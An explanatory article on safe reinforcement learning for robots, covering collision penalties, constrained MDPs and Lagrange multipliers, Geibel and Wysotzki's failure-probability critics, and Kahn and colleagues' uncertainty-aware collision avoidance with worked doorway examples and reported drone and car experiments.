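# Safety critics and collision avoidance in reinforcement learning

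## How a robot learns to avoid collisions, and why learning is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. For a robot that moves about, some of the errors are collisions. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) describe the resulting dilemma in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*: a robot can discover what an action leads to only by carrying it out, so it must hit things before it can learn not to, and a fast crash may wreck it. Their solution was to let the robot crash gently at first and speed up as its predictions became reliable.

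Many methods estimate danger from past experience and use the estimate to restrain the robot. One small example illustrates the concepts behind them. A wheeled robot must drive through a doorway, either fast or slowly.

### States, actions and critics

At every moment the robot is in some state, here its position, its speed and the position of the door frame. It takes an action, fast or slow, then enters a new state and receives a reward, a number the designer uses to express the task. Suppose a fast passage earns 10, a slow one earns 6 because it wastes time, and a collision earns nothing. Suppose also that the robot hits the frame in 20% of fast passages and 1% of slow ones. An episode is one attempt from start to end, and a collision ends it. States the robot must not enter, such as collisions and falls, are called unsafe states or failures. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick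 an action in each state, usually a neural network. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of getting from one state to the next together form a Markov decision process (MDP).

The robot should maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets this as assuming that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. The choice of γ matters for safety because it determines how much a future collision counts. A collision twenty steps ahead keeps 82% of its weight with γ = 0.99 but only 12% with γ = 0.9, where it hardly affects the robot's estimates.

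Those estimates come from a critic (also called a Q-function), a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the return after the robot takes action a in state s. In the doorway, a perfect critic gives the fast action a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the slow one 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. A robot trained on reward alone therefore learns to drive fast and hits the frame one time in five.

For earlier states the critic relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the value of what comes next:

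Q(s, a) = r + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward for the step (on average, if it varies), s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. One step before the doorway, rolling forward earns no reward. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that will then drive fast, the value of rolling forward is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A robot in training does not know the probabilities behind these numbers, so it corrects the critic a little after each step. If the critic's value for rolling forward is 5 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 5 + 0.1 × (7.2 − 5) = 5.22. Over many episodes, what happens in the doorway comes to affect the values of the states before it. A safety critic uses the same method to estimate future failure instead of reward.

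In actor-critic methods, the policy is a separate network, the actor, which is trained to favor actions that the critic rates highly. Many of these methods also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm can train on repeatedly. This helps when crashes are expensive, since one crash can be used for many updates. Only off-policy methods can use such data freely, because they can learn from actions chosen by any source, including older versions of the policy and human drivers, while on-policy methods need actions chosen by the current policy. *Reinforcement Learning* describes how estimates can diverge when an algorithm combines off-policy data, a neural network and training targets based on the network's own estimates. The data in the buffer can also be too narrow, since a buffer full of slow passages holds little evidence about fast ones.

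A robot can also plan instead of following a trained policy. In model predictive control (MPC), it uses a predictive model to compare several sequences of actions over a short horizon, executes the first step of the best one, and then plans again from its new state. The doorway robot might compare "fast, fast, fast" with "slow, slow, fast" by adding a penalty for delay to the collision penalty multiplied by the predicted probability of a collision. Replanning at every step lets the robot correct for errors in the model, but the comparison leaves out collisions beyond the horizon. Kahn and colleagues use MPC, assume that the equations of motion are at least approximately known, and learn only the probability of collision.

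### A price on collisions, or a budget for them

The obvious way to make the robot careful is to subtract a penalty c from its reward for each collision. Driving fast is then worth 8 − 0.2c and driving slowly is worth 5.94 − 0.01c, so driving slowly is better once c exceeds about 10.8. If the robot can also stay still, for a reward of 0, that becomes the best choice once c exceeds 594.

| Penalty per collision | Best policy | Collision rate |
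| --- | --- | --- |
| below about 10.8 | always fast | 20% |
| from about 10.8 to 594 | always slow | 1% |
| above 594 | stand still | 0% |

Suppose the owner can tolerate collisions in 5% of passages. No penalty reliably produces that rate. The robot always drives fast if the penalty is below the tipping point and always slowly if it is above. At the tipping point, every mixture of fast and slow is equally good, including always driving fast. The tipping point also depends on the reward. If the rewards for fast and slow passages both double, it rises to about 21.7, and a penalty of 15 no longer makes the robot slow down.

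Experiments show the same behaviour in larger problems. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and imposed a cost for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to collect any reward. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), agents that had to move at a set speed tended to stand still when the coefficient was too high and go too fast when it was too low. Tasks with higher returns needed larger penalties in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018). Returns also grow during training, so a penalty that suits the finished policy can outweigh the reward at the start and trap the agent in a poor solution.

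Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off and controls the level of safety only indirectly. Their smallest example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x instead. For every c below 1, its minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For every c above 1, its minimum is at 0, which is stricter than the limit requires. They grant that fixed penalties suit soft preferences and that moderate tuning is often good enough, but they object to using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements.

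The alternative is to state the requirement directly. In a constrained MDP, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected safety cost stays within a set budget d. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a cost of 1 for failure and 0 for everything else. Since a failure ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of failure, and a limit of "at most 5% of passages" becomes d = 0.05. The best doorway policy under this budget drives fast in about 21% of passages, for an average reward of 6.37. This odd policy shows that the budget limits only the average cost. Measures such as CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, assess the bad cases separately.

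To find such a policy, most methods turn the penalty into a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on safety cost that moves during training. Achiam and colleagues give the standard rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))

with α as the step size. Let λ be 4 and α be 20, and let the robot drive fast, so that 20% of the latest batch of episodes end in a collision. The new price is 4 + 20 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 7. Two more such batches raise it to 13, which is above the tipping point, and the robot slows down. Now only 1% of episodes end in a collision, so the price falls to 13 + 20 × (0.01 − 0.05) = 12.2. After another two slow batches it stands at 10.6, and the robot speeds up again.

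In the long run this robot drives fast in about 21% of batches, so its collisions average 5%, although no single batch is close to that figure. A real policy changes in small steps, which makes the swings more gradual but doesn't eliminate them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified these swings as a cause of violations during training. The standard rule only adds up past violations. They damped the swings by adding one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing.

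*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier, and addresses the harder case in which a network supplies a different multiplier for each state. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the multiplier's objective, which is a straight line for a fixed policy, so its exact optimum jumps from one extreme to the other. Adding a quadratic term makes the response continuous.

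A multiplier changes the policy gradually through training, whereas action filtering works while the robot is driving. The robot rejects or replaces a proposed action when the action's estimated danger exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the doorway robot would reject the fast action (20%) and accept the slow one (1%). It can do this from the first day if its danger estimates are reasonably accurate.

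### Two ways of being unsure

High collision costs are often not enough to prevent crashes during training. Kahn and colleagues tried raising the cost of collisions for a simulated drone whose collision predictor ignored uncertainty, and the drone did not crash any less during training. This is probably because the cost is multiplied by the predicted probability of a collision, so even a huge cost has little effect when the network wrongly predicts a probability near zero.

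A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) comes from too little relevant training data, and more data would remove it. The doorway robot has this problem if it has passed a thousand open doorways and now meets its first closed glass door. Outcome uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty) comes from chance in the world itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian who may turn left or right. Even unlimited data about pedestrians would not always be enough to predict which way this one will turn.

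Designers can train an ordinary network to output a variance along with its prediction, but Kahn and colleagues point out that this variance reflects only the noise in the training data. Training does not force the variance to be high on unfamiliar inputs, because the training set contains none.

A bootstrap ensemble gets at model uncertainty by training several networks on slightly different data. From a dataset of, say, 1,000 experiences, the designer draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and trains a network on the result. Repeating this with fresh draws and fresh initial weights gives an ensemble. The mean of its outputs is the prediction and their spread is the measure of model uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, all the networks have seen much the same thing and tend to agree. Where data are scarce, little ties them together.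 Five networks might produce these collision probabilities:

| Situation | Predictions of the five networks | Mean | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar open doorway | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 | very small |
| Pedestrian who may turn either way | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | very small |
| First glass door | 0.01, 0.05, 0.24, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.35 | large |

The pedestrian is more dangerous on average than the glass door, but the ensemble's risk estimate is highly uncertain only for the glass door, which is unfamiliar.

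MC-dropout uses one trained network to approximate a group of them, with less computation. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Designers normally turn dropout off after training. MC-dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and uses the spread of the outputs to measure model uncertainty.

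Both techniques have weaknesses. A large ensemble is slow to run, so Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on their real vehicles, which had to react in real time. They note that small ensembles often give inaccurate estimates. Dropout tends to understate uncertainty, and earlier work had found it overconfident on new observations, which is where a robot needs the warning. Both groups therefore combined the two. Lütjens and colleagues ran five networks with twenty dropout passes each, and the resulting hundred predictions took 32 milliseconds on average. Even so, disagreement is only a proxy, because all five networks can be wrong about the glass door in the same way.

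### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Safety during training and safety after training are different goals, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the doorway robot crashes 400 times while it learns and never crashes afterward. That is a success in a simulator, but in a real building the first bad crash might have ended the project.

The standard Lagrange multiplier method is expected to keep a policy within its safety limit only once training has converged, as Achiam and colleagues note. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains that until then, the current value of the multiplier may still lead to an unsafe policy. The four-legged robot that Achiam and colleagues trained with this method kept roughly to its limit for about 350 rounds of training, but when it learned to run, its safety cost rose faster than the multiplier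 could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier kept a simpler simulated robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its reward. Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm recomputes the multiplier at every update and restricts how far the policy may move, which bounds the violation at each step of training.

Even a method designed for safety during training cannot guarantee zero failures if it starts with no prior knowledge. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that a robot has to fail a few times when its only safety signal is a 1 at the moment of failure and all the data come from its own attempts. A designer can make the failures rarer, as Bharadhwaj's group aims to do, or gentler, as Kahn and colleagues did by using low speeds.

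The other option is to let the robot learn from failures somewhere harmless, in a simulator or in data from earlier runs. The risk then comes when the trained robot meets something that was not in its training. Lütjens and colleagues studied this problem by training an agent in simulation with obstacles that moved cooperatively, then testing it with noisy or missing observations, which it had never met in training.

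## Risk as the chance of reaching an error state: Geibel and Wysotzki

Limiting a robot's collisions or filtering its actions requires an estimate of how likely it is to fail. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk as the probability that a policy leads into an error state, their term for an unsafe state. They learned this probability as a value function separate from the one for reward. Later safety critics estimate much the same quantity with deep networks.

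Defining risk as the chance of reaching an error state was unusual. In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel had already contrasted this definition with the field's normal usage, where risk mostly meant the variance of the return. Variance is a poor guide to collisions because a robot that hits the door frame on every passage can have a return with zero variance.

### Two earlier meanings of risk

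Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, judged an action by the worst that could follow from it. Written for rewards, Heger's learning rule is

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ × max Q̂(s′, a′) )

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The estimates start high and can only fall. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce Heger's own example, in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but may bring only 44 + 2γ, while another always brings 310 + 2γ. The worst-case rule favours the second, which costs a single point on average. The trouble is that probability appears nowhere in the formula, so an outcome that occurs once in a million attempts counts as much as one that occurs every other time. García and Fernández cite a test by Gaskett, in a simulated world with a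 cliff and random movements, where the rule was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger also proposed a milder criterion that ignores outcomes rarer than a chosen probability. CVaR is another compromise.

Neuneier and Mihatsch left the return alone and changed how strongly the robot learns from surprises. Their rule, in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), which they developed further in 2002, starts from the usual surprise δ, the gap between what the critic predicted and what the latest step suggests:

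δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 − κ)δ if δ is positive or zero

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + κ)δ if δ is negative

With κ = 0, this is ordinary learning. As κ approaches 1, bad surprises dominate and the policy approaches Heger's. In the doorway example, the ordinary values are 8 for driving fast and 5.94 for driving slowly. With κ = 0.5, they become about 5.71 and 5.82, so the robot drives slowly.

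Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on an artificial stock price that tended to rise but became more likely to crash as it rose. The learner trained on 2,000 data points and chose between stocks and cash. As κ rose, it bought stocks in fewer situations, with only five at κ = 0.9 and none at the worst-case extreme. They then simulated 10,000 runs from a risky starting point at each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Compared with κ = 0, the two higher values reduced losses and left the distribution of gains almost unchanged, an attractive property that a penalty on variance lacks.

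They also showed that the rule converges when the values are stored in a table and κ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The values it converges to are harder to interpret. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the result has no formal counterpart in the classical theory of risk-sensitive control, which passes returns through an exponential function. Their own smoother rule has one, but only when the learning targets are normally distributed. The outcomes of a passage that either succeeds or ends in a crash are far from normally distributed.

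The value 5.71 is neither an average reward nor a probability of collision, so a robot's owner who can tolerate collisions in 5% of passages cannot use it to choose κ.

### Failure probability as a value function

Geibel and Wysotzki divide terminal states into error states, where something has gone wrong, and harmless states, such as a goal. The risk of a state s under a policy π, written ρ(s), is the probability that an episode starting in s and following π ends in an error state.

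To learn ρ with the machinery of reinforcement learning, they introduce a second signal r̄ alongside the reward. It is 1 on the step that enters an error state and 0 on every other step. Since the episode stops there, the signals of one episode add up to either 1 or 0, and their expected sum is the risk. It therefore has a Bellman equation of its own:

Q̄(s, a) = average of [ r̄ + Q̄(s′, a′) ]

with a′ as the action that the policy takes next, and with Q̄ set to zero once the episode is over. In the doorway, Q̄ is 0.20 for driving fast and 0.01 for driving slowly. One step earlier, with a policy that will then drive fast, rolling forward has a risk of 0 + 0.20 = 0.20. If the current estimate is 0.05 and the step size is 0.1, one experience moves it to 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.065. The same experience updates the reward critic, so the second estimate needs no extra driving.

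The equation contains no discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a 20% chance of collision twenty steps ahead would appear as 2.4%, and a robot with a 5% limit would continue towards it. Geibel therefore discounted the reward but not the risk. Without discounting, however, the equation may have more than one solution. If a robot stands still forever, the equation only requires the risk of standing still to equal itself, which is true of any number. The true risk is zero, but an estimate that starts at 0.5 will stay there. The solution is unique if every episode is certain to end.

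### Weighing reward against risk

The goal is a policy with a high return whose risk stays below a limit ω chosen by the user. This is a constrained MDP with failure probability as the cost. Geibel and Wysotzki approach it through a weighted sum of the two critics:

score(s, a) = ξ × Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

The robot takes the action with the highest score. With ξ = 0 the score depends only on safety, and a larger ξ gives reward more weight. Dividing the score by ξ shows that 1/ξ acts as a penalty per collision, so the tipping point of 10.8 in the doorway corresponds to ξ = 0.092.

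A fixed weight is still not a limit. Suppose that ξ is 0.1 and the owner's limit is 5%. The three ways of handling risk then give three different answers for the same two actions:

| Rule | Fast | Slow | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst possible return | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| Weighted sum with ξ = 0.1 | 0.1 × 8 − 0.20 = 0.600 | 0.1 × 5.94 − 0.01 = 0.584 | fast |
| Risk of at most 5% | 20%, not allowed | 1%, allowed | slow |

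The worst-case rule is useless here because both actions can end in a collision, and the rule doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of one from a 20% chance. At a wider gate, where slow passages never fail and fast ones fail once in a million, the worst-case rule requires the robot to drive slowly, while the other two rules allow it to drive fast.

Geibel and Wysotzki adjust the weight ξ during learning to keep the risk within the limit ω. They start with ξ = 0, so that the robot first looks for the safest policy it can find. If even that policy exceeds the limit, no value of ξ will meet it. Otherwise they raise ξ in steps, letting both critics and the policy adapt before checking the estimated risk again. They stop when the risk exceeds ω and keep the last policy that satisfied the limit. With steps of 0.02, the doorway robot drives slowly from ξ = 0 to ξ = 0.08. At 0.10 it switches to driving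 fast, the risk jumps to 20%, and the search returns to the slow policy.

A Lagrange multiplier also adjusts a penalty on risk, but it keeps rising and falling, which is why the robot in the previous section alternated between fast and slow batches. Geibel and Wysotzki's search ends with one deterministic policy. This is more stable but gives up some reward, since always driving slowly earns 5.94 on average, while the best random mixture under the same 5% limit earns 6.37.

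### What the mathematics guarantees

The probability of failure can be expressed exactly as a value function, but Geibel and Wysotzki call their learning algorithm heuristic.

Its best case is the one in which reward and risk have the same discount factor. The weighted sum is then an ordinary value function for the combined reward ξr − r̄, and for each fixed ξ the standard convergence results for learning with a table apply. Raising ξ also has a predictable effect. Let one policy, with return V and risk ρ, be optimal for ξ, and let another, with V′ and ρ′, be optimal for a larger weight ξ′. Each has the best score under its own weight:

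ξV − ρ ≥ ξV′ − ρ′ and ξ′V′ − ρ′ ≥ ξ′V − ρ

Adding the two inequalities gives (ξ′ − ξ)(V′ − V) ≥ 0, so the return cannot fall as the weight rises. The first inequality implies that the risk cannot fall either. It is therefore reasonable to raise ξ until the risk reaches its limit.

This argument fails when the reward is discounted and the risk is not. Suppose ξ = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the robot starts ten steps before the doorway. From there, discounting reduces the reward to 35% of its value but leaves the risk unchanged. Driving fast scores 0.08 and driving slowly scores 0.20, so the best plan is to drive slowly. At the doorway, driving fast scores 0.600 and driving slowly scores 0.584, so the robot drives fast. The weighted sum no longer satisfies a single Bellman equation, and the best policy may depend on how much time has passed as well as on the state.

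Even with equal discount factors and perfect estimates, the search can miss the best policy that respects the limit. For example, the doorway robot could also have a medium speed that earns 6.40 and fails in 4% of passages. Its average return would be 6.14, which is better than driving slowly, and its risk would be below the 5% limit. But no weight ξ selects it, because medium beats slow only when ξ is above 0.147, and fast already beats medium when ξ is above 0.086. The search again returns the slow policy.

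García and Fernández object that both this method and Neuneier and Mihatsch's transform the values and so lose the true long-term worth of the actions. The objection seems fair for Neuneier and Mihatsch's reweighted surprises, which combine reward and danger into one number. It applies less well to Geibel and Wysotzki, who combine the two critics only to choose an action and can still read each one separately.

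### A tank with unpredictable inflows

After testing the algorithm in a grid world, a map of squares that includes error states, Geibel and Wysotzki applied it to a problem from chemical engineering. A feed tank collects liquid from other parts of a plant and passes it to a distillation column, which separates the liquid into its components. The inflow varies randomly. The controller sets the outflow, which should stay close to a fixed rate to avoid disturbing the column, but the tank level must also stay within bounds. A constant outflow would eventually let the tank get too full or too low. The system enters an error state when the level leaves the permitted range, and the outflow's deviation from its target takes the place of the reward.

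Engineers had already formulated the task with chance constraints, which require the bounds to hold with at least a given probability, and had found an optimal solution under certain assumptions about the plant. The tank is therefore a good test, because the learned policy can be compared with a known optimum. Geibel and Wysotzki report that their algorithm solved the task and also worked when they relaxed some of those assumptions. A learner that works from sampled inflows does not need a formula for their distribution.

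The experiment is evidence that the method can find a controller that stays within a chosen level of risk once trained. It is weaker evidence about safety during learning, because the tank was simulated and could overflow as often as learning required. García and Fernández's main criticism is that the robot must visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate risk well. A hundred fast passages through the doorway, a modest sample for checking a 5% limit, would cause about twenty collisions. Starting with ξ = 0 does not avoid this, because a robot that only minimizes risk must still learn what is dangerous.

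### Cameras and unfamiliar states

Geibel and Wysotzki stored their estimates in tables and small neural networks, which suited a grid of squares or a tank described by a few measurements. Neither could handle raw images from a robot's camera. An image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, and even if every pixel were either black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 1,200 digits. A table cannot hold an entry for each, and the robot would almost never see the same image twice. A small network of the time could not learn from raw images which patterns of pixels show a door frame, so someone first had to choose a handful of useful measurements for it to take as input.

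Q̄ also includes no measure of its own reliability. In a table, the entry for a state that the robot has never visited still has its starting value. If that value is 0, the first closed glass door looks perfectly safe. If it is 1, every new state looks fatal, and the robot has no reason to approach one and learn otherwise. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) keeps Geibel and Wysotzki's error states but adds a separate notion of risk that depends on whether a state is known or unknown. A designer can at least count the visits to each state in a table, but a network provides no such count. It extends what it has learned to every new input, so its risk estimate for an unfamiliar glass door looks no different from an estimate based on experience.

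## Slowing down when unsure: Kahn and colleagues' drone and car

A network that reads camera images needs some substitute for the visit counts that a table can keep. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, built an early one for a radio-controlled car that drove through buildings without a map. A planner that guarantees safety must always be able to stop within the space the car's laser scanner has already covered, so it slows from 4 m/s to 1 m/s before a blind corner. Richter and colleagues trained a model to predict collisions from four hand-designed measurements, such as the distance to the nearest known obstacle. Their planner would take the same corner at 6 m/s when the model had relevant experience. When it had none, the model used a cautious default, and the car drove as it would under the guaranteed-safe planner.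 In familiar kinds of surroundings, the car was 80% faster than with the guaranteed-safe planner.

Kahn and colleagues wanted a robot that slows down in much the same way but learns from raw camera images, without hand-made measurements or a fallback behaviour written by an engineer. They used a single formula that penalizes fast motions when the networks disagree.

### Predicting a collision from an image and a plan

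The predictor's input is the current camera image joined to a sequence of commands that the robot could carry out next. The drone's images have only 16 by 16 grey pixels, and each command sets its horizontal velocity. The network is small too, with two hidden layers of 40 units each. Its output is a single raw score f, which the logistic function turns into a probability:

L(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

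A score of 0 becomes 0.5, −2 becomes 0.12 and −5 becomes 0.007.

The training labels come from the robot's own records of images, commands and collisions. The training program cuts these records into stretches of H steps and labels each stretch 1 if a collision happened anywhere in it and 0 otherwise. In simulation, H was 6 and each step lasted 0.2 seconds. If the drone hits a pillar on its ninth step, the stretch from step 2 to step 7 gets a 0 and the stretch from step 4 to step 9 gets a 1.

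Kahn and colleagues' predictor estimates the probability that a particular plan leads to a collision within the next 1.2 seconds, during which the drone travels 60 cm at 0.5 m/s. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function instead estimates the probability of failure under a policy that the robot follows until the episode ends. The records already show whether a collision occurred in each stretch, so the predictor can be trained by ordinary supervised learning, without a Bellman equation. However, its estimate leaves out collisions beyond its horizon, as do those of later short-horizon predictors.

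A bootstrap ensemble and dropout together produce many scores for each plan. Dropout switches off 20% of the units in simulation and 5% on the real vehicles. The mean of the scores is E[f], and their standard deviation, sd[f], measures model uncertainty.

### The cautious estimate

The planner works with this probability of collision:

cautious estimate = L( E[f] + λ × sd[f] )

The designer fixes λ in advance (it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier with the same symbol). For a plan with a mean score of −2, the estimate is L(−2) = 0.12 if there is no spread, and L(−2 + 2) = L(0) = 0.5 if the spread is 2 and λ is 1.

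The five networks from the doorway example give the following results, once their probabilities are converted back into raw scores:

| Situation | Estimate with λ = 0 | Estimate with λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar open doorway | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Pedestrian who may turn either way | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| First glass door | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 changes the greatest estimated danger from the pedestrian to the glass door, because the networks disagree about the door.

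The formula adds the spread to the raw score before applying the logistic function, because that function is almost flat at both ends. Suppose half of the networks give a score of −4 and the other half −12. As probabilities these are 0.018 and 0.000006, so close together and so near zero that their mean plus twice their spread is only 0.027. The raw scores, however, have a mean of −8 and a spread of 4, so with λ = 2 the cautious estimate is L(−8 + 8) = 0.5. This protects the robot when its networks are wrongly confident, but it also slows the robot unnecessarily when their predictions of a safe passage are correct.

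### From doubt to speed

The robot looks for the plan with the lowest cost:

cost = task cost + cautious estimate × c × speed²

The task cost grows as the robot departs from its target velocity, and c sets the weight given to collisions. Because speed is squared, the penalty for a crash at 1 m/s is four times the penalty at 0.5 m/s, in line with the energy of the impact.

Suppose a drone should fly at 1.6 m/s, its task cost is the shortfall from that speed, and c is 2. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the estimated probability is the same at every speed. The plan with a mean score of −2 then has these costs:

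| Speed | Task cost | Total if the networks agree (0.12) | Total if they disagree (0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 m/s | 0 | **0.61** | 2.56 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.1 | 1.16 | **1.35** |
| 0 m/s | 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The drone flies at full speed if the networks agree and at 0.5 m/s if they don't. Even an estimate of 1, a certain collision, would not stop it, because the total penalty would then be lowest at 0.25 m/s. Near standstill, the squared speed is so small that going slightly faster always reduces the total penalty. The drone therefore moves slowly into unfamiliar places and continues to collect data there. The doorway robot with a very high collision penalty did not move at all, because its collision penalty was the same at every speed.

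The planner uses MPC with a fixed set of motions. The drone has 190 straight ones at various angles and speeds, and the car has 49 curves, each at a constant speed and steering angle. When the networks disagree, the planner can therefore also turn towards a direction in which they agree, if the detour has a smaller penalty than slowing down.

After each batch of episodes, the robot retrains the networks on all the data it has collected. Early on, the networks should disagree about nearly everything, so the first collisions should happen at low speed. As data accumulate, the networks should disagree less and the robot should drive faster. Commands are part of the input, so a robot that has only driven slowly has little evidence about fast commands, and its networks should keep disagreeing about those for longer. If the disagreement limits speed as intended, the speed rises in stages.

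### The simulated drone and the constant penalty

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on three vehicles:

| | Simulated drone | Parrot Bebop 2 drone | Radio-controlled car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Look-ahead | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Episodes per run | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| λ | 0 and several higher values | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

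The simulated drone had to fly past a single pillar with a radius of 20 cm. Each run had 20 training iterations of 20 rollouts, or episodes, each. With λ = 0, the drone came close to its target speed by the end but hit the pillar at high speed during training. With higher values of λ, it had fewer and slower collisions during training but took longer to learn the task, and with the largest values it never reached the target speed.

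These results alone do not show that the spread carries any information. Adding any positive number to the score raises the estimated danger and so increases the penalty for speed. A slower drone crashes more gently, even if the number is unrelated to what is in front of it. To test this, Kahn and colleagues replaced λ × sd[f] with a constant k, the same for every image and plan, so that the estimate became L(E[f] + k). Values of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and the drone worse at its task. With k = 100, training became much safer, but the drone stayed far from its target speed.

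The result for k = 100 makes sense, because a constant that large pushes the estimate to about 1 for almost any plan. The cost then penalizes speed regardless of the risk, and the drone in the worked example would fly at 0.25 m/s everywhere, even through familiar open space. The result for k = 10 is more surprising. A constant of 10 turns a score of −2 into a probability of 0.9997, so if it did not prevent crashes, the scores just before them were presumably often below −10. That would mean that the networks made badly wrong predictions with high confidence.

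The comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the ensemble responds to the drone's surroundings, because an equally cautious constant reduced performance far more. But the gap between 10 and 100 is wide, and a constant between them might have balanced caution and performance better than any of the four tested.

### The Bebop drone and the car

The real drone also had one obstacle to fly around. It started with six demonstrations by a human pilot, four successful flights and two crashes. During training, the pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision. The collision counts therefore depend partly on the pilot's judgement, and the drone never learned from the impacts the pilot prevented.

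With λ = 2 the drone had substantially fewer collisions than with λ = 0, especially at higher speeds. In one illustrated training sequence, the drone first flew slowly without hitting anything, then flew faster and collided, and on the next iteration passed the obstacle at high speed. On average, though, the cautious drone took longer to approach 1.6 m/s and had not reached it when training ended after five iterations.

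They suggest two explanations for this. The ensemble may have exaggerated its uncertainty, which would leave the robot permanently overcautious. The drone may also have learned a poor solution, because nothing in the method makes it explore. These two problems could make each other worse, because a drone that flies slowly for lack of data about fast flight never gathers the data that would let it speed up.

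The car started with no demonstrations, and no one intervened to prevent crashes. It hit obstacles at whatever speed it was going, and switches on its front bumper registered the impact. Each experiment took about 15 minutes of driving. With λ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s than with λ = 0, and it reached similar speeds. After training, both versions completed almost 70% of their episodes without a collision, so accounting for uncertainty made no visible difference to the finished policy. With only two runs per setting, the 13% difference could easily be chance. The drone experiments provide stronger evidence, with five runs per setting and a larger effect.

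### Can disagreement be trusted?

The method depends on the networks' predictions differing when the input is unfamiliar. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, doubted that ensembles, bootstrapping or dropout give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. They trained a separate network to recognise unfamiliar images and had the robot switch to a safe standard behaviour when one appeared. In familiar surroundings, their robot drove 50% faster than it did with the standard behaviour. But someone has to design the safe behaviour first, which Kahn and colleagues had set out to avoid.

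Kahn himself took part in a direct test. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, trained collision predictors on about 53,000 motions that a radio-controlled car had made in one building. They tested them on about 29,000 motions from another building, where the corridors had different widths and the floors, walls and ceilings looked different. A predictor called for human help when a crash seemed possible within two seconds, and each predictor that measured uncertainty called earlier when its uncertainty was high. The test assumed that help always arrives in time. The more often a predictor calls for help, the more crashes it averts and the less time the car spends driving itself:

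| Predictor | Crashes averted at 50% autonomy | Crashes averted at 90% autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network, no measure of uncertainty | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Dropout | 82.0% | 56.8% |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Bootstrap ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

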